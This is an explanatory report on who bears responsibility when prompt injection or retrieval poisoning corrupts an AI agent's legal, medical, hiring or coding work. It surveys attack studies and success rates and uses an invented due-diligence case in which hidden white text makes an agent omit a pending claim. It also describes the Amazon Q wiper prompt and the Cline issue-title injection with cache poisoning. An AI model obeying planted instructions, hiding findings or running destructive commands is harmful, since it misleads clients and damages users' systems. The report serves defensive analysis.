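# Who is responsible when injected content corrupts an AI agent's professional work

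## The attack, the parties and the meanings of "responsibility"

An AI agent is a software system that runs a language model repeatedly, feeding the result of each step into the next, and that can use tools such as a search engine, a document store or a code editor. Law firms, consultancies and software companies use agents to prepare work product, meaning the advice, filings, reports and code that a professional delivers. Much of what an agent reads comes from outsiders, such as a contract drafted by the other side, an applicant's CV or a code library maintained by strangers. Injected content is text that an outsider plants in such material to change what the agent produces. If the attack succeeds, a client may get bad advice even though the lawyer, the firm and the makers of the tool all meant well. The question of who is responsible then has several answers, which may differ.

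### How an agent assembles its working text

A language model works only from its training and one long text, the context, which it continues one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that sells the tool writes the start of the context, called the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the job and the tone. The user's request comes next, followed by documents that software adds. In its catalogue of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. A user asks for a company's quarterly income, the software fetches the earnings announcements, and the model answers from the system prompt, the question and the announcements together.

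The system usually fetches documents by their resemblance to the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question Q into a list of numbers, and another, f_T, does the same for each document T in the collection. The system then scores every document as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where Sim is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It copies the k highest-scoring documents into the context. The formula includes no check of whether a document is true or who wrote it.

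An agent repeats this loop many times. A web page it opens early can still be in its context when it drafts the final paragraph. Some agents also keep notes between tasks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that planted text can enter this stored memory and resurface in later work, long after the original source has gone.

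### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from something to read

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what counts as a command, so the database never executes the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models allow no such fix, because they only predict the next token and have no separate channels for data and instructions. The essay gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that text as an instruction.

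Developers use tags to separate the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and tool output, and they train models to use tool output without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags internally to tell the parts apart. They put identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. The scores depended almost entirely on how the text sounded,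 even when the tags were wrong.

The case that matters for professional work is a document phrased like a request from the person in charge. Ye and colleagues found that text written in a user's style but tagged as tool output still registered mostly as user text in the several models they examined. Their probe detects an internal association, and a model can have that association and still decline to act on the planted text, so experiments are needed to show how often models do act on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. It is roughly right to say that models often ignore a planted instruction, but nobody can promise that they will.

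### Planted instructions, planted falsehoods and honest errors

Indirect prompt injection is injected content in the form of an instruction, placed in a document, web page, message or code repository that the agent reads for someone else. The attacker doesn't use the tool, whereas in direct injection the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. NIST observes that the person harmed is often the tool's own user. The demonstrated effects it lists include wrong summaries, answers the attacker chose in advance, and the suppression of particular sources. Hiding the instruction takes little skill. For example, white text on a white page is invisible to a human reader, but text-extraction software still extracts it.

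Retrieval poisoning needs no instruction. The attacker places false or slanted material in a collection that the agent searches. Lu and colleagues give the example of the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Willoughby. Their planted passage acknowledges that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts revealed a labelling error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. To work, the passage has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and then has to influence the answer more than anything else the model has read. The attack leaves the model unchanged, unlike training-data poisoning, which alters what the model learns.

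Sources disagree on whether poisoning a document collection is a form of indirect prompt injection. NIST classifies it as one, whereas *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the two as separate points of attack. Separating them is useful in practice because they require different checks. Input screening, which checks a document for hidden or hostile text before the model reads it, can look for commands addressed to a machine. A planted falsehood contains no command, so catching it requires checking the facts.

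The line between data and instructions is less clear than the definitions suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should process the refund. If it is forged, a statement presented as fact has the effect of a command. An agent that cannot check the approval cannot tell which email it has, and a rule to ignore all such statements would also exclude genuine approvals. They therefore argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. They accept that separating data from instructions makes sense for simple uses, and summarising a set of contracts looks like one, because the agent doesn't need to follow the contracts' instructions to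 summarise them. But Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, point out that contracts are full of legitimate commands, some of them now addressed to AI reviewers. They distinguish text that directs the review, for instance by ordering the reviewer to omit a finding, from text that claims an authority over the review that its author lacks.

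Hallucination differs from prompt injection because no outsider intends the false statement the model produces, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe two Connecticut decisions from the summer of 2026 that illustrate the difference. One concerned a litigant who hid instructions to AI in court motions, and the other a lawyer who filed invented citations. The judge in the hidden-text case distinguished the two by intent.

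The distinction matters for responsibility partly because an injection has, at least in principle, a culprit outside the firm. It also changes which checks would have worked. Output review, a check of what the model produced before anyone uses it, can catch an invented citation because the reader can look up the case and fail to find it. An omission gives the reader nothing to look up, so the reviewer has to go back to the documents, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Bush and Gray write that a compromised summary may look accurate, and that every sentence in it may be accurate.

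Some errors fall between the two. A collection may hold a false document that nobody planted, such as an outdated memo. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a study of how different retrieval systems cope with poisoning, uses a single plausibly worded false document to represent this kind of innocent corruption. An outdated memo and a planted one can have identical text. Investigators would have to look for evidence of intent in who uploaded the file, when, and who stood to gain, and they may never find it.

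### The parties

Six parties recur in these disputes.

| Party | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The outsider who plants the content | The planted text |
| Developer | The company that trains the underlying model | How readily the model follows planted text |
| Vendor | The company that sells a tool built on the model | The system prompt, document handling, screening and warnings |
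| Deploying firm | The organisation that uses the tool in its work | Which tasks and documents the tool gets, and who checks the results |
| Signing professional | The person who approves, signs or merges the work | Whether the work goes out |
| Client | The person or company that relies on the work | Usually little beyond the choice of firm |

One company can fill two rows. A developer that sells its own legal assistant is also the vendor, and a firm that builds a tool in-house takes on the vendor's tasks. The Frontier Model Forum divides agent security differently, among developers, deployers, providers of tools and of the software that runs the model step by step, third parties whose sites agents visit, and users. Its list omits the client and the person who signs the work, which is natural in a brief about security. But professional work depends on the signature, and the signer may never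 have opened the tool.

The table deliberately omits the agent. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can have tasks but no legal duties or liability.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Porter and colleagues take four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing an event, holding a role with duties attached, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally answerable. The causal sense excludes few parties, because the test they suggest counts as a cause any necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. When an injection corrupts a memo, the planted text passes that test, but so may the model's weakness, the firm's decision to use the tool, and the signature on the memo. Moral blame falls most plainly on the attacker, who is often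 unknown or out of reach. The dispute among the remaining parties is more practical and concerns four things.

A client who claims compensation wants someone to pay for the loss. The law decides who owes the money, and it may be a party that did nothing to cause the loss. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that such a party can be vicariously responsible, as an employer can be for an employee.

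Responsibility to a regulator or professional body is separate, with its own rules and penalties. Bush and Gray cite the American Bar Association's Model Rules on competence and supervision, which a lawyer may breach by failing to screen inputs or verify important outputs. A disciplinary body can act even if the client has lost nothing.

One meaning of "responsible" is bearing the final loss under a contract. A firm that compensates its client may recover the money from its vendor or insurer, unless a clause it accepted earlier rules this out. *AI the Next Frontier of PE Deal Risk* (2026), a note on private equity deals by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns that employees typically accept a platform's terms at the point of use, without legal review, and that those terms then govern the vendor's liability.

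In its forward-looking sense, "responsible" means having the job of preventing a repeat. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a study of military AI, quotes a declaration on responsible AI that frames this sense as a question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reproduces a list that separates that question from the question of who is liable. *What's my role?* names three ways in which roles fail: nobody assigns the job, two parties both hold it, or nobody tells the holder. David C expects the risk of injection to persist whatever anyone builds, which makes the job awkward to accept. Whoever takes it on has to manage the remaining risk and sometimes decide that a task is unsuitable for a language model.

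Different parties can be responsible for the same failure under each meaning. Suppose the doctored CV leads a recruitment agency's tool to pass an unqualified pharmacist on to a hospital. A court might order the agency to compensate the hospital, and the professional regulator might discipline the agency's chief pharmacist, who certified the candidate. The agency's insurer might reimburse the payment, while the vendor's terms block any claim against the vendor. Yet the vendor, which has paid nothing in this example, may be the only company able to change how the tool handles invisible text. The four meanings need to be kept separate because it is unclear whether the vendor would make that change anyway.

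### An invented case: the data room

Lawyers already use AI for tasks in which an injection could do serious damage. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* describes the growing use of AI in due diligence, the investigation of a company before a purchase, including to summarise pending litigation. Heimann and colleagues stress that contract review means reading documents written by a counterparty who may want to steer the result. Few such attacks have been documented, however, and Heimann and colleagues had to plant their own instructions in real contracts to study the problem. The following case, used as an example throughout, is therefore invented.

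A company wants to buy a smaller manufacturer. The seller opens a data room, an online collection of the manufacturer's contracts, accounts and legal papers. The buyer hires a law firm to review the documents and report on the manufacturer's liabilities. The firm uses an agent licensed from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model.

A distribution agreement in the data room contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that summarises the documents to leave out a former distributor's pending claim against the manufacturer. The papers for that claim are in another folder, in ordinary readable form. Someone on the seller's side added the instruction, but it is unknown who did so or whether the seller's management knew. Nobody at the law firm, the vendor or the developer knew about it.

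The agent processes both files. Its summary describes the manufacturer's other disputes correctly but omits the distributor's claim. The firm bases its memo on the summary, and a partner signs the memo and sends it to the client. The client completes the purchase at the agreed price. The distributor's claim then succeeds, and the client loses $2 million.

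## Experiments and counts: how often injected content changes the work

In the data-room case, the client lost money only after several things had gone wrong. Someone planted the text, the agent followed it, the partner missed the omission, and the client relied on the memo. The probability of a loss is therefore a product:

P(loss) = P(planted) × P(followed, if planted) × P(missed, if followed) × P(costly, if missed)

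Most experiments measure how often a model follows planted text, and surveys of real documents count how often someone plants it. Figures on what reviewers miss and what clients lose as a result are much harder to find.

### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the contestant could write text into one item the agent would read next, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. To win, the contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's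 final answer. In one scenario, which resembles the data room, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the contestant plants a message to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email and finance software (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

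A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet contestants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Contestants also kept succeeding at a roughly constant pace as they made more attempts, so a low rate helps most against an attacker who gets only a few tries. A seller who can license the same legal assistant as the buyer's lawyers could test attacks in private and upload only the version that worked. That version might still fail when the lawyers' assistant reads it, since many successful attacks did not work every time the researchers reran them on the same model.

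Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the average includes clumsy attempts, so it understates what a skilled attacker with the same information could do. When the researchers took 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

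### The same model in two coding editors

Tests on commercial coding tools produced far higher rates. For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 different instructions in coding rule files, which programmers download to give an AI editor a project's conventions. They asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to reorganise a codebase according to those rules, and logged the commands the editors ran. Between 41% and 84% of the planted instructions led to a matching command, depending on the editor, model and project.

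Several differences from the competition push these figures up. The planted text arrived in a rule file, which an editor should normally obey. The attackers did not have to hide anything from the user, and the researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking for approval. The attack template also presented each command as a compulsory part of the job. In a smaller test with 20 commands, versions of the template that kept this framing succeeded up to 19 times. Of two versions that removed most of it, one succeeded once and the other never did.

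The comparison between editors is the most useful one for assigning responsibility. With the same project and instructions, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 77% of the time in Cursor and 41% in Copilot. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, they succeeded 69% and 52% of the time. Each pair used the same model, so the gap came from something the editors' vendors had built around it. Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, on versions from mid-2025, and the ranking may have changed since. They also measured commands run on the programmer's computer, which can steal passwords or delete files but don't necessarily put a flaw in the code a client receives.

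### Medical advice, peer review and planted facts

Fewer studies have tested professional advice. For the best-known one, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, across 12 scenarios. Half the conversations contained injected text, some of it invented guidelines and evidence reviews. The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with injected text, compared with 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the 108 injected conversations, the bad recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

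The three models were already old and cheap, so the researchers added a small test of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried to get the models to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. In both tests they inserted the text into the patient's own message, as malicious software in the patient's browser might. An outsider who can only edit a document has the harder task of getting the model to treat that document as a request. The study is good evidence of how bad the advice becomes once a model treats injected text as a request, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

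Peer review is closer to the data room, because the document's author also wants to influence its assessment. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 study in the journal *Scientometrics* by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin. They hid instructions in 100 real papers, gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a favourable review worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. The results may differ from the competition's because a favourable review looks like a normal answer, whereas running a strange command or deleting a file does not. If so, rates from tests of harmful actions may not predict how often injected content slants advice.

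A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai is relevant to retrieval poisoning because it tested whether models accept a false passage once they have it. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), the researchers put false medical claims into realistic hospital notes and social-media posts and ran more than a million prompts through nine models. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, apparently describing the same study, gives an overall acceptance rate of 32%. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models failed to flag this as unsafe. Because the false claim was already in the prompt, the 32% rate does not reflect how hard it is to get a poisoned passage retrieved.

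Planted data can also get past defences that stop planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised false data as information that an agent normally trusts, such as the name of a comment's author. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held the success rate of planted instructions to 0.7% or less.

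### What developers publish

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four developers had disclosed by the spring of 2026.

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks used | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, 129 environments | Adapted to the model's responses | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
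| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 writing code | Adapted to the model's responses | 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 using connectors, which link it to outside services | Already known | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Meta | Protective software around a model, 97 benchmark tasks | Public benchmark | 17.6% without protection, 1.75% with it |
| Google | Gemini 3 | None reported | No injection rate |

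The companies can't be ranked from this table because their tests differed. If OpenAI's score is one minus the attack success rate, then 3.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, up from 0.2% for its predecessor. That is far below Anthropic's 31.5%, but OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's attackers could change their approach after each failure. Meta tested its protective software instead of a finished product. Google published no number, so the table doesn't show whether its model is better or worse.

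Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that one attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1. The lower observed figure suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, even after repeated attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

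Anthropic's 0.5% browser figure applies to its own products with all their safeguards switched on. Other vendors reach the model through an API, a connection for software, which doesn't include those safeguards. A vendor may add its own, but a law firm cannot infer their quality from Anthropic's number. The firm needs a figure for the tool it is buying, tested on the sort of documents it will read.

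Comparisons over time within one company are somewhat safer. On Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. However, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding. The tests also change, and Anthropic based its claim that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark. The spring figures no longer describe Anthropic's newest products, which are its November models. Their system card has a separate section on prompt injection, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

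### Whether some injections must succeed

Better safeguards have greatly reduced attack success rates, but could they reduce them to zero? Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their informal argument about the travel refund with a short proof.

Suppose an agent has an observation O, which contains everything it has verified and every claim it has been unable to verify. The refund email can produce the same O whether the approval in it is genuine or forged. The agent's policy can depend only on O, so it pays with the same probability p in both situations. Its error rates are:

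P(pays the forged request) = p

P(refuses the genuine request) = 1 − p

The two rates add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or higher. An agent with a fixed rule, for which p is 0 or 1, always gets one of the situations wrong. Another check helps if it makes the observations differ, but the attacker may then find a new pair of situations that the check does not separate.

The algebra is sound, but the argument applies to a given job only if such pairs exist in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem does not prove they do. They expect the pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent new contexts without limit and each check covers only some of them.

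Their main experiment shows how easily an attacker can exploit a missing check. A user asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages, and a second model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply. The attacking model had three runs of up to 15 revisions for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The emails also worked on other models, with success rates of 63.3% on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

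This is strong evidence that current agents are easy to deceive, but weaker evidence that deception is unavoidable. Checking the user's sent mail or asking the user would have exposed a forged message, but the assistant's instructions didn't allow it to ask before sending. Designers of real assistants can have them do both, though this would make the assistants somewhat slower and less convenient.

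The proof also treats the two errors alike, although one can do much more harm than the other. The seller has no authority to tell the buyer's lawyers to leave out a claim, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring every such instruction, including the white text in the distribution agreement. Neither the vendor nor the firm can use the proof as an excuse if the agent obeys that text. The proof would matter more if the seller had uploaded a forged letter stating that the distributor had settled, since a genuine letter could contain the same words. The agent could not tell the two apart from the data room alone, though a lawyer could still ring the distributor's solicitors to check.

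### Whether reviewers notice

The competition, the editor tests and the medical study measured only the model's output. None of them tested whether a lawyer, doctor or programmer would spot the problem, so their success rates don't measure how often bad work reaches clients.

The competition gives the closest evidence on whether a reader would notice a hijacking, because it scored concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly 53% of those cases its final answer also met the conditions for concealment. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its final answer met the conditions in about 24% of those cases. A reader who saw only the final answer might therefore have had a clue in about half to three quarters of the successful hijackings. But a language model scored the answers, and a busy partner might miss a clue that the model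 detected. Agents usually keep a log of their steps, which would show more. Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, though they did not test this.

In a few known cases, people have caught planted text by eye. Search Engine Journal reports that Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, found tiny white instructions in several CVs while hiring a laboratory technician, and that court staff noticed unusual white space in the Connecticut litigant's filings. In both cases someone was looking at the original document. A partner who reads only the agent's summary would not see these visual signs. These cases also don't give a detection rate, because people who miss planted text don't know to report it.

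Checking for something that may not be there is also slow. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) validated their detector for *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, they could check a flagged CV by looking at the suspicious passage. For an unflagged CV, they had to compare the whole extracted text with the visible page, which they did for 100 of 61,151. A partner checking a summary for omissions also has to compare it with the whole source, and the documents are longer.

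Having another agent review the work does not remove the problem. Choi and colleagues planted a fake record of an earlier step, which led coding agents to merge a malicious change without reading the code. Microsoft (2026) warns that people do not always check an assistant's recommendations as they would check an unfamiliar website. The worry is reasonable, but Microsoft does not measure this over-reliance.

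### Hidden text in CVs and assistants' memory

Two field counts help estimate the first term of the equation, how often someone plants text. Retellings of both have left out some details.

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. Search Engine Journal reported this under a heading about hidden instructions, although it explained in the article that most of the hidden text contained none. In the sample's two collections, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged CVs held only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. That leaves about 140 CVs with instructions, or 0.07% of the total. The other flagged CVs are closer to retrieval poisoning, and some of the hidden skills may have been real.

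The 1% figure is approximate, and the uncertainty in both directions is wider than it suggests. In a manual check on one of the collections, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct, which would reduce the overall figure to about 0.9%. The error from missed CVs could be larger. The researchers found no hidden text in the 100 unflagged CVs they inspected, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of unflagged CVs could still contain it. They reasonably call their estimate a lower bound.

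Applicants were also hiding keywords from human readers before AI screening, when the target was an ordinary search program. In the longer of the two collections, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

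Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. Many of the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The planted words reached the assistant as though the user had typed them, so this differs somewhat from an agent reading a doctored document.

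Microsoft did not say how many links it examined, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 31 companies. It counted attempts, and it notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The finding still matters for responsibility because every case traced back to a real business with a product to promote, and ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available. The attacker in a professional dispute may therefore turn out to be an identifiable company.

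### Using test results after a loss

However much foreseeability matters legally, a developer or vendor would find it hard to claim in late 2026 that injection was unknown, because developers publish its success rates and customers can read them. A small firm's position is less clear, because it can learn little about a contract-review tool from a published rate for a browser agent.

Tests with and without a safeguard are more informative about prevention. In Anthropic's browser test, safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Some safeguards take almost no effort to add. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made one authorised request and one unauthorised request to contact an outsider. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of the threads, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6%. When the user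 added that external messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero. GPT-5.2's rate fell only from 65% to 12%, so a deploying firm's instruction can be adequate with one model but not with another.

None of these results measures harm. Nobody in the experiments hired the wrong candidate, took the wrong drug or overpaid for a company, and the field counts record planted text but not whether it affected a decision. A general success rate also cannot show what happened in a particular case, because agents sometimes leave things out for reasons unrelated to injection. Models can also give unsafe advice without an injection, as they did in 4 of Lee and colleagues' 108 control conversations.

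The same method could help with a real dispute. An investigator in the data-room case could run the agent many times on the seller's documents, with and without the white text, and compare how often the summary omits the distributor's claim. The investigator would need the original files, the firm's instructions and the model version the vendor was using that day.

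## Incident reports: what was blamed when coding and consulting tools were corrupted

Outsiders rarely get the files, instructions and model version they would need to rerun a failed task. They have to rely on incident reports, such as the company's notice, the disclosure by whoever found the flaw, press coverage, and entries in public databases. The cause a company names affects what gets fixed. If it blames a stolen password, the job of fixing the problem goes to the people who manage passwords, and the agent's design may not change.

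Four cases between July 2025 and March 2026 have enough public detail to compare. Two involve coding tools, one a consultancy's internal assistant, and one a legal research tool. None matches the data room exactly. In the coding cases, an outsider changed software that users then installed. In the other two, security firms found a weakness and described what an attacker could do with it.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt in an official release

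Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), programmers had installed its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor more than 964,000 times. The extension's code is in a public repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request.

A maintainer must normally accept a pull request before it affects the product. But AWS also used an automated service, CodeBuild, to build and test pull requests as they arrived, which meant running strangers' code. AWS (2025) later explained that an intruder had used one of these builds to copy the contents of the machine's memory, including a token (a kind of password for software) that CodeBuild used to access the repository. Anyone with the token could change the code as well as read it.

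The intruder claimed to have opened the pull request on 13 July 2025. On 17 July AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained a planted prompt with instructions for the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The prompt came in the vendor's own software, so customers would have received it even if they screened every incoming document.

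AWS reported no damage to customers. It wrote in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from executing. The intruder claimed to have made the prompt defective on purpose, and told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". 404 Media broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

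Accounts conflict on how close the attack came to succeeding. The security company Wiz wrote in *CodeBreach* that the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator quoted by the technology news site The Stack, doubted that AWS could know no customer had lost anything. The prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, which AWS cannot read. Quinn's objection would fail if the error kept the code from running anywhere, because AWS could establish that from the code alone. The objection is stronger if Wiz is right that the code partly ran.

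AWS blamed the token, which it called "inappropriately scoped". Matt Moore, the technology chief of Chainguard, agreed that this was a credential leak and told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told SC Media that coding agents run with high privileges on a programmer's laptop and that the programmer is not in control. Itay Ravia of Aim Security wanted the editor to detect hostile prompts. Each of the three men stressed the weakness his own company works on, but their explanations are compatible, because the token let the prompt in and the agent's privileges determined how much the prompt could have destroyed.

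AWS's immediate fixes addressed the cause it had named. It revoked the token, removed the planted code, released version 1.85.0, and added protection to CodeBuild against memory copying. It also advised customers to stop automatically building pull requests from strangers, which left part of the prevention to them.

That repair was incomplete. In August 2025 Wiz looked at four other AWS repositories that built pull requests only from approved contributors. AWS had listed those contributors by their GitHub account numbers, but the filter accepted any number that contained an approved one. GitHub numbers new accounts in sequence, so Wiz waited until the count came close to a suitable number and then registered 200 automated accounts at once. One of them passed the filter and its pull request triggered a build, which let Wiz copy a token from the memory of a process that the July repair had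 not covered. The token gave Wiz administrator control of the code library behind AWS's web console.

AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours and checked its other open-source repositories. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), it blamed "project-specific misconfigurations" and wrote that CodeBuild itself was not at fault. Wiz blamed both episodes on a broader mistake, letting untrusted contributions start a build that had powerful credentials in memory. AWS has since added an option to require approval before such a build starts, which addresses more than the misconfigurations it blamed.

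### Cline: ignored warnings and a token that stayed live

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers had celebrated 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent to their public repository to sort incoming issues, which are users' bug reports. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, so Cline was a deploying firm as well as a vendor.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found a serious weakness within days and eventually published it in *Clinejection* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Cline's software copied the title straight into the prompt of an agent that could run commands. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, containing an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. A script in the package ran on installation, so the model could not inspect it first.

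Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instruction every time. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded least often against the same model. The two results are hard to compare because Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, but the request may have looked harmless because programmers routinely install packages. A firm can't rely much on a model's low average rate if its agent does work in which the attacker's request looks normal.

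The triage agent did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so an attacker had to reach them through the cache, a store of files that automated jobs on GitHub share to save time. The attacker could make GitHub delete the legitimate files by filling the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and could then put doctored ones in their place. The job that published Cline's test version each night would load those files and expose its publishing tokens, which also worked for the main version. GitHub had made the attack easier in November 2025, when it began clearing an overfull cache immediately instead of every 24 hours.

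Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

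Someone else may have found the weakness first. Khan noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They were the kind that Cacheract causes, a cache-poisoning tool Khan had written and released. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token, checked all its releases and found none that were unauthorised.

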